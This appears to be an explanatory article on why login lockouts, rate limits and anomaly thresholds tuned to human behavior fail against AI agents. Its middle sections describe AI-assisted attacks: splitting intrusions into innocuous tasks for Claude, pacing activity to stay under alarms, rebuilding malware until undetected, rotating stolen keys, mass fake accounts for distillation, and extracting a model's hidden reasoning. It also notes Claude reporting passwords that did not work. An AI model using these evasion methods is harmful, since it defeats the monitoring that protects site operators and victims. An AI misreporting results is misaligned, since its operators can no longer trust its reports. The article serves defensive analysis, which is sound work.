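# Safety thresholds set for human behavior and how they fail with AI agents

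## What is a safety threshold, and how is it fitted to human behavior?

A safety threshold is the value at which a protective rule changes its response. For example, a login page might lock an account after ten wrong passwords, or a server might stop answering a visitor after 100 requests in an hour. The people who choose these numbers mostly base them on human behavior, such as how often people mistype, how fast they click, and how much they buy in a day. That worked well enough while nearly every user was a person or a fairly crude program.

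Services that set thresholds for human users now also deal with AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, usually for a person or organization, called its principal. Because an agent doesn't click or tire the way a person does, a threshold that suits people can let an agent's harmful activity pass as normal or lead a service to block a legitimate agent as an attack.

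Login limits depend on guesses about how people behave, and Microsoft has explained its own publicly. According to Microsoft's *Account Lockout Policy*, someone who tries "more than a few" wrong passwords might be an intruder working by trial and error. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014) describes how Microsoft's recommended limit changed twice in a few years. For Windows 7 it was 50 wrong attempts, with a 15-minute lockout, which gave an attacker up to 200 guesses an hour. For Windows 8 the company cut it to 5, after long discussion with outside security bodies. Microsoft reasoned that a typical user is unlikely to get a password wrong five times without having really forgotten it, and that someone who has forgotten it will probably have to call the help desk anyway.

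Then Microsoft's support engineers started seeing a lot of accidental lockouts, and the threshold went up to 10, or 40 guesses an hour. The argument about typists may well have been right, but by 2014 people also had phones and tablets that logged in for them with saved passwords. After a password change, an ordinary email app could retry the old password many times in a short while. This could exceed a threshold designed for human typing even though the user hadn't mistyped anything.

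A control is any rule, check or procedure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. The rule that locks an account after 10 failed logins is a control, and 10 is its threshold. Calibration means choosing a threshold from data or assumptions about how users behave. The control and its threshold can come from different sources. For example, a US government requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, obliges organizations to limit consecutive failed logins but leaves each organization to set the number.

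The number chosen for a threshold often has little evidence behind it. In *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout*, Renaud, English and colleagues (2014) pointed out that the three-tries rule was close to universal, yet no empirical evidence showed that three was the best number. Their own simulation suggested that three might be too strict. In *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, Brostoff and Sasse (2003) analyzed ten weeks of real logins by 386 users who were not held to the usual limit on attempts. Only 10% of attempts failed, and they predicted that raising the limit from three tries to ten could cut requests for password reminders by up to 44%.

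A threshold can also be based on an attacker's odds. NIST, the US standards institute, allows at most 100 consecutive failures in its guidelines on proving identity online, and explains the figure as a balance between the chance of a lucky guess and the trouble of recovering a locked account. An attacker with 100 tries at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Careful people have at various times chosen limits of 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 for much the same control, mostly because they made different assumptions about users and about which mistake was worse.

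### Two kinds of mistake

A control makes a false positive when it flags legitimate activity, and a false negative when it lets harmful activity through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that the control flags, while precision is the share of flagged activity that is harmful. The two can be very different. For example, suppose a site gets 100,000 login sessions in a day, and attackers are behind 100 of them.

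| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate sessions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Harmful sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All sessions | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%, and the control catches 90% of the attacks. Yet precision is only 90 out of 1,089, about 8%, so eleven of every twelve flagged sessions belong to legitimate users. This happens because legitimate sessions outnumber attacks by about a thousand to one, so even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false alarms than caught attacks. If attackers were behind 1,000 of the sessions, precision would rise to nearly half with no change to the control or its error rates. Precision depends on the mix of attackers and legitimate users, which is one reason to care when the population of users changes.

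Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. According to Tenable's *Ensure that account 'Lockout Threshold' is less than or equal to '10'*, a lockout threshold below 3 often locks users out, and the resulting alerts wear down the staff who read them, while a threshold above 10 gives an attacker more guesses in the same time.

The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. NIST requires fingerprint and face readers to accept an impostor no more than once in 10,000 tries, but only recommends that they reject the rightful owner less than 5% of the time. The second limit is 500 times looser, which is sensible when the owner can try again or use another method.

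### Cutting off the tail of normal use

Operators usually calibrate controls that count things, such as requests, connections or downloads, from records of ordinary use. They count each user's actions in each short window of time, then set the threshold at a high percentile of those counts. If they choose the 99th percentile, 99% of the counts fall at or below the threshold, and they accept in advance that about 1% of normal windows will trigger the control.

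In *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection*, Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2009) asked about a dozen IT staff at four companies and a university how they set the alarms on employees' computers. The staff said there was no standard rule for balancing false alarms against missed attacks, but a common choice was to aim for roughly the 99th percentile, because that caps false alarms at 1% by definition.

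Setting a threshold at a percentile of a user's normal traffic fixes the false positive rate but not the false negative rate. Let *g* be the user's normal traffic in a window, *b* the traffic an intruder adds, and *T* the threshold. The false positive rate is the probability that *g* is greater than *T*, and the false negative rate is the probability that *g* + *b* is less than *T*. The second probability depends on *b*, which the operator doesn't account for when choosing *T* this way. An intruder who adds little enough traffic to stay under *T* therefore goes undetected, however well the operator has measured normal use.

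Barman and colleagues counted in 15-minute windows, and an eight-hour day has 32 of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, each computer raises a false alarm about once every three working days for each kind of traffic monitored. Across 350 computers, that is more than a hundred false alarms a day.

One finding from the same study bears directly on agents, though it concerns office workers using Windows XP laptops in 2007. The researchers calculated a separate 99th percentile for each of 350 employees at one company, and the cutoff for one common kind of network connection ranged from 50 per time window for some users to 7,000 for others. A single limit near the top of that range would allow an intruder on a quiet user's machine to make thousands of connections without setting off an alarm, while the busiest users would constantly exceed a limit near the bottom. Barman and colleagues recommended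 individual thresholds, or at least separate thresholds for a few groups, but several of the administrators they polled preferred one setting for everybody because it made compliance easier to check.

Current practice is much the same. In *Monitoring web application traffic for configuring rate limit on Azure Front Door*, andrewmathu (2025) works through an example for Microsoft's web filtering service, using a week of logs from a demonstration site to find each network address's busiest five minutes. Most addresses peaked well below 30 requests. The second busiest reached 106 and the busiest 459. For such data, andrewmathu recommends ignoring the maximum and setting the limit near the 90th or 95th percentile, and suggests 120 to 150 requests per five minutes.

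That limit is above every address in the sample except one, so the percentile looks like a justification for putting the limit in a gap already visible on the chart. The same post gets 20 to 30 when it uses averages instead of peaks. It also describes a burst like the 459 as a possible sign of "abuse or automation", a pairing that made more sense when customers rarely used software to act for them.

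Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, is more explicit about whom the limit should fit. In its *Find appropriate rate limit*, the operator picks a quiet period, charts the request rates of the 50 busiest visitors, and moves a line up and down the chart to see whom a given limit would catch. The operator then tries the limit on a period with a known attack, and runs the rule in a mode that only records violations before letting it block anyone. An optional early step is to filter the data down to "non-automated/human traffic", which removes software from the sample so that the limit is fitted only to people.

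This is still much better than what came before. According to Cloudflare's *New! Rate Limiting analytics and throttling* (2023), customers who could only tell visitors apart by network address were "left guessing the threshold" until the company released the charting tool. Google Cloud's rule for its own filter is rougher. It uses no percentile and sets the limit 10% to 30% above the baseline volume of traffic.

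Newer tools calibrate thresholds continuously. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* describes one that counts each session's requests in ten-minute periods over the past seven days and shows the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. It then suggests a single combined limit, which Cloudflare prefers to any one percentile because many outliers can make a single percentile cause false positives. The suggested limit changes with traffic, so if agents became a large part of ordinary traffic and made more requests than people, it would presumably rise, which would also let attackers make more requests.

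### Limits that nobody wrote down

All of the thresholds so far are numbers on a settings page. Many other limits were never written down, because effort, fatigue or office hours kept people within them.

Even a written limit depends partly on how much effort people are willing to make. Margosis says a lockout aims to slow attackers until guessing passwords becomes impractical "or at least not worthwhile", and whether it is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes. Other limits consist entirely of effort. For example, a shop may promise to refund the difference if a price drops soon after a sale. The customer has a set number of days to claim, but claims are also limited because hardly anyone goes back to check the price of a television they already own. The shop can afford the promise partly for that reason, though this may not be written down anywhere.

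Similar cases are common in offices. A clerk can approve only so many payments in a working day, which limits how much fraud can get past the clerk. An employee with access to a large archive could in principle read all of it, but in practice gets bored and stops. An editor's inbox stays manageable because each submission takes its sender hours to write.

When something changes, an administrator can look up a written limit, count how often it is triggered, and adjust it. An unwritten limit isn't recorded anywhere, and no alarm goes off when it stops holding, so the first sign of failure is likely to be a bill or a backlog.

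OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells personal agents called Dots. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent noticing that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checking the store's price-match policy, and starting a refund request once the user approves. It also describes an agent catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Neither use is abuse, since the store offered the refund and the customer is entitled to shop around. But both remove effort that had kept the number of claims and cancellations down.

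### How many agents, doing what

Personal agents went from a specialist product to a mass one in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan, and opened them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on December 2. Dots keep working between conversations, and Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that they will soon have their own email addresses. Many services use email addresses to tell customers apart. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. They can make purchases for US subscribers, with the subscriber's approval.

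The best numbers are for Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in the US and Canada on September 8. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported that Meta's chief executive told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent and a quarter of adopters used it every day. The number of people who set up an agent overstates how many people use it. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, a few weeks after the launch more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, so roughly a million people used it in a given week without prompting it.

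They mostly use it for shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200. In Muse's first week, Meta had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits because the volume of purchases was, in Zuckerberg's words, "above what any of us expected". Osmonbekov notes that Zuckerberg didn't say by how much.

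## Why does a threshold that works for people fail for AI agents?

When Muse's purchases hit Stripe's credit limits, Meta could ask Stripe to raise them because both companies knew who was buying. Most website operators don't know who is behind a burst of fast, regular requests, so they have to guess whether it comes from a customer's agent or a thief's, using a threshold based on human behavior.

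A threshold that works for people can fail for AI agents in five ways, and each can be shown in a line or two of arithmetic. The examples below use invented numbers unless they cite a source.

### Legitimate agents land where attackers used to be

A limit works best when customers and attackers behave differently enough for it to separate them. Suppose a site's limit catches 400 attackers a day and wrongly flags 1,000 people. Its precision is 29%, meaning that 400 of its 1,400 flags are real attacks. Then customers start sending agents, and the limit also flags 30,000 of those a day. It still catches the same 400 attackers, but they are now 400 of 31,400 flags, so precision falls to 1.3%. At five minutes per flag, daily review time rises from about 117 hours to more than 2,600.

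Precision was low in the earlier login example because attackers were rare. Here the false positive rate has also risen. Suppose the 1,000 people flagged were among 100,000 human customers, a rate of 1%, and the 30,000 agents were among 50,000, a rate of 60%. Agents are then a third of the legitimate users and cause 97% of the false alarms. The overall false positive rate goes from 1% to about 21%, even though the rate for people is still 1%. The operator could raise the threshold until most agents stay below it, but it would then miss many of the 400 attackers too.

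When attacks are rare, harmless activity can cause most of a detector's alarms, which is an old problem in security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even a detector that never misses an attack needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson wrote that at this level "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". From studies of power stations and paper mills, he judged that most operators would lose faith in a detector once half its alarms were false.

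Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more activity without a matching rise in intrusions. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) concluded that the problem remained 22 years later. Agents add much more harmless activity. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on corporate security, describes agents using company resources far more often than staff do, on systems that must authorize tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second. On the public web, AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

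### Attackers with agents land where people used to be

A person needs patience to stay under a threshold. Suppose a company flags anyone who opens more than 100 records an hour, and an intruder wants 24,000. At 1,000 an hour, the intruder would need a day to open them all but would be flagged almost at once. Opening 90 an hour would avoid the flag, but it would take just over 11 days of working around the clock, which few people would do.

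A simple script can wait 11 days too, but an agent can also vary its searches, stop at night, and open records in an order that would make sense for an employee. If three-quarters of the 400 attackers in the earlier example learned to do this, the limit would catch only 100 of them, and precision would fall from 1.3% to 0.3%.

There is good evidence that attackers disguise what they do, but less evidence that they slow down. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign against roughly 30 organizations by a group that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, identified as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group's software split each attack into small jobs for Claude, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and each job looked legitimate by itself. But Claude worked at several operations per second at its peak, and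 the sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign.

Counting the distinct techniques an attacker uses may not help much either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and scored each for risk from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. A threshold on the number of techniques would either miss this group or also flag dozens of less dangerous accounts.

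Attackers can also hide in other users' normal traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid service. The activist's tool rotated among the keys so that its requests mixed with the rightful owners' requests. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) expected sufficiently advanced AI to blend into normal behavior in general, which would weaken any control that looks for unusual behavior.

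Attackers now also disguise bots as AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported that one marketplace received 414,210 visits that tried stolen passwords under a fake AI-agent identity.

### A limit per account multiplies with accounts

If a service allows *L* actions per account, someone with *N* accounts can take *N* × *L*. With a limit of 100 requests an hour, 1,000 accounts can make 100,000 requests an hour without any of them breaking the rule. The limit held most people to 100 requests an hour only because they didn't bother to open a second account.

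Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a much higher ratio of agents to owners. In early 2026, the security company Wiz got into the site's exposed database and found 1.5 million registered agents belonging to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site did not limit registrations. A cap of *L* posts per agent would have allowed the average owner 88 × *L* posts, though many of those agents may never have posted anything.

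The clearest figures come from cases of illicit distillation, in which companies secretly collected Claude's answers to train their own AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three companies made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, or roughly 667 per account. Anthropic later published figures for more campaigns, and for three of those campaigns we can calculate a daily average.

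| Campaign | Exchanges | Fake accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3,000,000 | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

Many people send a chatbot 6 or 13 messages in a morning, so no daily limit per account could have stopped the average Moonshot or Xiaomi account without also stopping many ordinary customers. Alibaba's 850 requests per account per day is more than most people would send, but it is only about one request every 100 seconds, which isn't much for an agent writing software.

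These campaigns demonstrate the multiplication but provide little evidence about agents, because much of the traffic was ordinary automation and Moonshot was forwarding questions from its own customers. But software is increasingly opening the accounts too. Anthropic found one criminal operation whose bots filled in sign-up forms, used paid services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out, read the confirmation emails and got through the identity checks. The operation then stored the finished accounts for later use.

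A service can respond by counting something scarcer than accounts. In the earlier campaigns, Anthropic connected accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A customer may also get ten times the intended allowance without trying to evade the limit, by running ten agents that each have their own email address.

### Small chances add up

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

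A control that stops 99.9% of attempts gives each attempt a 0.1% chance of success. Someone who gives up after 10 tries has a 1% chance of getting through. After 100 tries the chance is 9.5%, after 1,000 it is 63%, and after 10,000 it is above 99.99%. The control is equally effective on every try, and it was adequate mainly because people gave up.

A limit on each account gives less protection when an attacker can try many accounts. NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts keeps the odds of guessing a six-digit code at about 1 in 10,000 for any one account. But an attacker who tries 10,000 accounts, and will accept access to any of them, has a 63% chance of getting into at least one without exceeding the limit on any account.

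Real attempts are rarely independent. Anthropic reports that one company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude's defenses rejected the vast majority, but some tricks worked, and the company then used those in a larger attack. After the first success, *p* was presumably far higher than before, so the formula understates what a persistent attacker can get.

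The average chance per try can also overstate how likely repeated tries are to succeed. Suppose half of all systems have a flaw that each try finds with probability 0.2%, and the other half have no flaw. The average chance per try is still 0.1%, but 10,000 tries against one system now succeed only about half the time, because every try against a system without the flaw fails. Persistence helps most when an attacker can vary the approach or move to another target.

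The same formula applies to false positives. If a legitimate customer has to pass five independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, at least one will flag the customer 4.9% of the time. With twenty checks, this rises to 18%. If each check wrongly flags 10% of agents, five checks will flag 41% of them. In practice, an agent that fails one speed check will probably fail the others, so the combined rate is likely to be lower.

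An agent that behaves exactly like a person can still trigger more false alarms if it runs for longer hours. With the 15-minute windows and 1% false positive rate from the study by Barman and colleagues, and assuming the windows are independent, an employee has about a 28% chance of at least one false alarm in an eight-hour day. An agent running 24 hours a day has three times as many windows, which raises the chance to about 62%.

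### Harm grows until somebody stops it

The damage from an attack that a control fails to prevent is roughly

harm = action rate × response time × loss per action

where response time runs from the start of the harmful action to the moment somebody stops it. Suppose a security team takes 30 minutes. An intruder copying 10 records a minute by hand gets 300 records. An agent copying 200 a second gets 360,000, which is 1,200 times as many, although the team was just as quick. To hold the agent to 300 records the team would have to stop it in 1.5 seconds.

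The formula assumes a steady rate and an equal loss each time, but real harm has a ceiling. At 200 records a second, the formula gives a loss of 360,000 records over a 30-minute response time. A database of 50,000 records would be empty in just over four minutes, so responding after 30 minutes would be no better than not responding. A rate limit of 100 records an hour would hold one account to 50 records in that half hour, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts would still get all 50,000.

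Agents also let one attacker do more at once. In Anthropic's example of a database theft from the espionage campaign, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and the operator 2 to 10 minutes. At ten minutes of attention for every four hours of Claude's work, one operator could in principle run 24 such jobs at once. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the action rate in the formula should count only actions that succeed.

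Whole break-ins are slower than 200 records a second might suggest. In one criminal case from 2026, Anthropic found that attackers using Claude took about three hours to get from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A team that responds within 30 minutes could have stopped them if it had noticed the first step.

In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026), which calls this the "breakout time." AI isn't the only reason for short times like these. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time for one criminal group to hand a victim over to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That was largely because the first group now installs the second group's malware, or a way in for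 it, during the original break-in.

Some decisions no longer leave time to ask a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives the example of cutting off a computer that is sending out stolen data, and argues that a person should decide in advance what an automated system may do without asking.

### Haven't bots always done this?

Programs attacked computers at machine speed long before AI agents went on sale. In 2000, Axelsson's list of what intrusion detection was meant to catch began with outsiders using prepacked "exploit scripts". PYMNTS's *Nine Out of Ten Firms Struggle to Manage Bot Traffic* (2026) describes bots as the internet's new majority. So it's reasonable to ask whether agents are anything more than additional bots.

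The objection is mostly right for three of the five mechanisms. A plain script can spread its requests over many accounts, make 10,000 attempts at something that rarely works, and copy a database before anyone reacts. Many sites never solved those problems. Rijo reported that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten bots in a test. Anthropic also says that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI.

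The big change is that the software now often acts for a customer. Sites always welcomed some bots, such as search engines' crawlers, but a program at a login or checkout page seldom belonged to a shopper. A site could therefore treat automation itself as a sign of attack and lose very little business. Now that millions of people have personal agents, a site that does this loses real sales. This is probably the best-supported difference between agents and older bots, and it holds even if agents are no more capable than scripts.

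Agents also adapt to new obstacles, whereas a script tends to stop at one its author didn't foresee until the author rewrites it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, looks at the result and revises the plan, with a memory of earlier steps. The survey adds that monitoring with static rules works poorly when attack patterns keep changing.

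Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. A new detection rule used to give defenders time because people had to rewrite the tools. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new rules faster than defenders write them.

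The remaining differences are cost and skill. An operator can pay almost nothing for the computing used in an attack, as when the activist used stolen keys and their owners were billed. The study by Guru and colleagues comes closest to measuring the role of skill. Each account's risk score combined the attacker's profile, the AI model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill had only a weak correlation with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Over the year to March 2026, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second.

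Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also designed the score and chose accounts it knew enough about to classify. The study has no comparison group of attackers using ordinary scripts, so we can't tell from it how much of the danger comes from agents.

Adaptation appears to have been limited as of March 2026. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, where adapting to surprises matters most. Far more used AI beforehand, to write or disguise malware. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself, but Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks had become.

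## What happens to rate limits when the user is an agent?

A rate limit caps how many actions an account, IP address or API key may take in a given period. Most people never reach one, because they spend most of their time on a site reading. An agent reads a page in a moment, so it tends to send a burst of requests during a task and then nothing until it gets another. Whether a site lets the burst through depends partly on how it counts requests.

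### Three ways to count fifty calls

Suppose a hotel-booking site lets each user's software make 30 requests a minute. An agent comparing rooms makes 50 requests in ten seconds, then none for an hour.

With a fixed window, the site counts each user's accepted calls, refuses more once the count reaches 30, and resets the count to zero at the start of each minute. If the agent starts 20 seconds into a minute, its first 30 calls get through and the other 20 have to wait for the next minute. If it starts 55 seconds into a minute, 25 calls fall on each side of the reset and all 50 get through.

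A sliding window removes this dependence on the clock. The site stores the time of every accepted call, and when a new call arrives, it counts how many it accepted in the previous 60 seconds. The agent gets 30 calls through no matter when it starts, and the 31st has to wait until the first is a minute old. The site has to store up to 30 timestamps for each user instead of a single number.

A token bucket holds permits, known as tokens. Each call uses one, and the site refuses calls when the bucket is empty. New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. If *B* is the bucket's capacity, *r* the number of new tokens per second, and *t* the seconds since the last check, then

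tokens now = min(*B*, tokens before + *r* × *t*)

With *B* = 30 and *r* = 0.5 (again 30 a minute), the agent's first 33 calls get through because a few new tokens arrive while it uses up the old ones. After that, it can make one call every two seconds.

| Method | Calls accepted in the first ten seconds | Time to finish if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, starting 20 seconds into a minute | 30 | 44 seconds |
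| Fixed window, starting 55 seconds into a minute | 50 | 10 seconds |
| Sliding window | 30 | 64 seconds |
| Token bucket, capacity 30 | 34 | 40 seconds |
| Token bucket, capacity 50 | 50 | 10 seconds |

Over the whole hour the agent makes 50 calls, less than 3% of the 1,800 that the limit allows. A person who clicked every three seconds would make 1,200 calls in that hour without a refusal. The agent's long idle period gives it almost no extra allowance, because a full bucket can't hold more tokens and neither kind of window counts calls more than a minute old.

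The token bucket probably suits agents best, because the operator can set the size of a burst separately from the long-run rate. But a bucket of 50 requests would also let an attacker try 50 passwords at once, so a setting that makes sense for looking up room prices would be a mistake on a login page.

Even a company that runs agents itself can misjudge the rate limits they need. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) describes a February morning when agents failed partway through for about half of the people using one AI model in the code editor VS Code. GitHub had set that model's rate limits too low. The launch had raised no concerns, but a surge of European traffic the next day exceeded the limits.

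### What a count of requests leaves out

One request can cost far more to serve than another. In July 2025, GitHub (2025) began charging one "premium request" for a whole session with its coding agent, regardless of how complex the task was or how many files the agent changed. Less than a year later, GitHub (2026) announced that it was abandoning the scheme. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same, and GitHub had been paying much of the difference. The premium request was a unit of billing, but a rate limit that counts requests has the same weakness.

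A rate limit restricts the number of actions but not the harm each one can do. Thirty price lookups a minute are harmless, while thirty refunds a minute could be expensive, and a single request to export the customer list could be worse. An operator can reduce some of this risk by setting separate limits for reading, paying and deleting.

Parallel agents run honestly under one account have to share its rate limit, which leaves their user with less capacity than someone who gets around the limit by opening many accounts. If five agents start the hotel task together and share a bucket of 50, they send 250 calls in ten seconds and the site accepts about 55. Most of the refusals each agent gets are caused by the other four.

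Something similar may have happened inside GitHub on April 9, 2026. According to GitHub (2026), one of its internal services exceeded the rate limits on an API, the interface through which programs call each other. On average, about 84% of requests to start a Copilot agent session failed over four and a half hours, and waits peaked at 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A caching bug kept the service marked as over its limit after the limit had expired, so the outage kept recurring. GitHub doesn't explain how the limit worked, but failures on that scale suggest that many users' sessions shared one limit.

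### When refused requests come back

Software usually retries failed requests. If it makes up to four attempts, a failing server can receive four times its normal load. Retries can also multiply across layers. If an agent calls a tool, the tool calls a gateway and the gateway calls a server, with up to four attempts at each step, one action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the server when it is least able to handle them.

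The usual remedy for excessive retries is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, with some random variation so that programs don't all retry at once. A retry budget caps retries at, say, 10% of a program's normal requests. People also retry, by refreshing the page, but they get bored and stop.

GitHub's troubles in 2026 are the best-documented case of a platform struggling with growth from agents. In October 2025 GitHub started a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its scale at the time, mainly because use of coding agents had accelerated sharply since late December. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, according to a post by GitHub's Vlad Fedorov quoted in *GitHub Outage* (2026).

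On August 17, a new peak in traffic overloaded the machines that distribute requests in one of GitHub's data centers, and people had trouble logging in to many of its services for more than seven and a half hours. GitHub (2026) traced the failure to a component that did not scale up when it reached its limit, and to retries that turned a partial failure into a broader one.

The worst of the retries came when slow replies triggered a hidden bug in VS Code. Requests to the service that issues Copilot's login tokens rose from the normal 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub's incident write-up, quoted in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026). As Hochstein points out, GitHub couldn't send everyone a repaired editor in the middle of an outage, so its engineers had to block the requests on arrival and then let them back in gradually.

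Agents were probably responsible for only part of this. GitHub says they are the main cause of its growth, but its account of August 17 does not separate their traffic from people's, and the tenfold surge came from a bug in an ordinary code editor. Agents had helped use up GitHub's spare capacity, but the case shows the effect of retries on a system with little capacity left more clearly than it shows the effect of agents.

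GitHub also had trouble setting its emergency limits that month. During an outage on August 6, its internal rate limits slowed the recovery until staff raised them. On August 26, a burst of work overloaded a database, and the limits staff set by hand were at first slightly too high to protect it. GitHub had no automatic way to reduce the load and has since promised to add one.

In a comment quoted in *GitHub Outage*, Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who has written about overload protection at Google, argues that an overloaded system should reject its lowest-priority traffic, and that a rejection should make the sender slow down instead of retrying. He thinks adding capacity is the wrong lesson to take from the outage. A reader who manages hundreds of machines that run GitHub jobs found his proposal naive and asked which paying customer GitHub should turn away first.

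Agents may make it a little easier to decide which requests to drop first, since many of their jobs run in the background with nobody waiting. A platform could offer a cheaper, low-priority class for such jobs and drop them first. Without the discount, everyone would presumably mark their work as urgent.

### Charging for cost, or limiting the principal

With a small change, a token bucket can account for how much computing each call uses. The site takes more tokens for calls that use more, instead of one token for every call. But a server often can't tell how much computing a request will use until it has done the work.

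GitHub made two changes to the limits on its GraphQL interface, where one request can ask for a large, nested set of data. GitHub's *GraphQL API resource limits* (2025) introduced a cap on the computing resources a single query can use, regardless of how many queries the customer sends or how fast. A query that reaches the cap returns partial results and an error. GitHub's *Including timeouts in primary rate limits* (2025) made requests that time out count toward the customer's hourly limit, so a program that keeps repeating a query too large to finish now uses up its allowance.

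Charging by usage gives the principal a reason to keep an agent under control. It does little against thieves, because the owner of a stolen key gets the bill. The amount of computing a request takes measures the burden on the server, which can be tiny for a very harmful request. For example, deleting a database may take less computing than searching it.

Another option is to give each principal one allowance, which all of that principal's agents share. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". They want websites to replace "block unless permitted" with "rate limit unless escalated". Under their plan, agents would fall into tiers:

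- An anonymous person's agent gets free access up to a rate limit.
- A subscriber's agent inherits the subscription.
- A crawler that collects text to train AI models needs a license.
- A site blocks an agent only for malicious behavior.

The proposal responds to a real change in how sites treat software. Bandara and colleagues report that from July 2025 to January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers. Publishers had a reason to block AI crawlers. In mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while Google's fetched about 14. But these figures don't cover agents working for a site's own readers.

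Bandara and colleagues propose measuring access in a different kind of token, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. Their sample policy gives an anonymous person's agent 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 75,000 words of English. A person would need about five hours to read that much, so the example happens to be close to a human limit. How much information an agent gets from this allowance depends on the format of the text. The paper cites a finding that text prepared for agents uses 67.6% fewer tokens than an ordinary web page, so the same allowance would cover about three times as many articles in that format.

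The sample policy sets no limit for a subscriber's agent, which seems to be a mistake. A publisher can offer people unlimited reading because nobody reads the whole archive in a weekend. An agent could, and so could a thief with the subscriber's credentials. The tiers also depend on agents declaring their purpose honestly. The paper proposes digital signatures to prevent impersonation, but a signature can only confirm who sent a request, not what the sender will do with the answer. Bandara and colleagues leave publishers to set the actual limits and have not tested the scheme on a working site.

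### Making agents pay in computation

A site that can't identify or bill its visitors can still raise the cost of each visit. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) proposed making agents solve a puzzle that requires a lot of reasoning from their AI model before the site lets them in. The extra computation would be affordable for one visit but expensive for a million.

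Kumar and colleagues set four criteria for such a gate:

- Asymmetry: the site can make and check a puzzle cheaply, but solving it is expensive.
- Scalability: the site can produce billions of different puzzles at low running cost.
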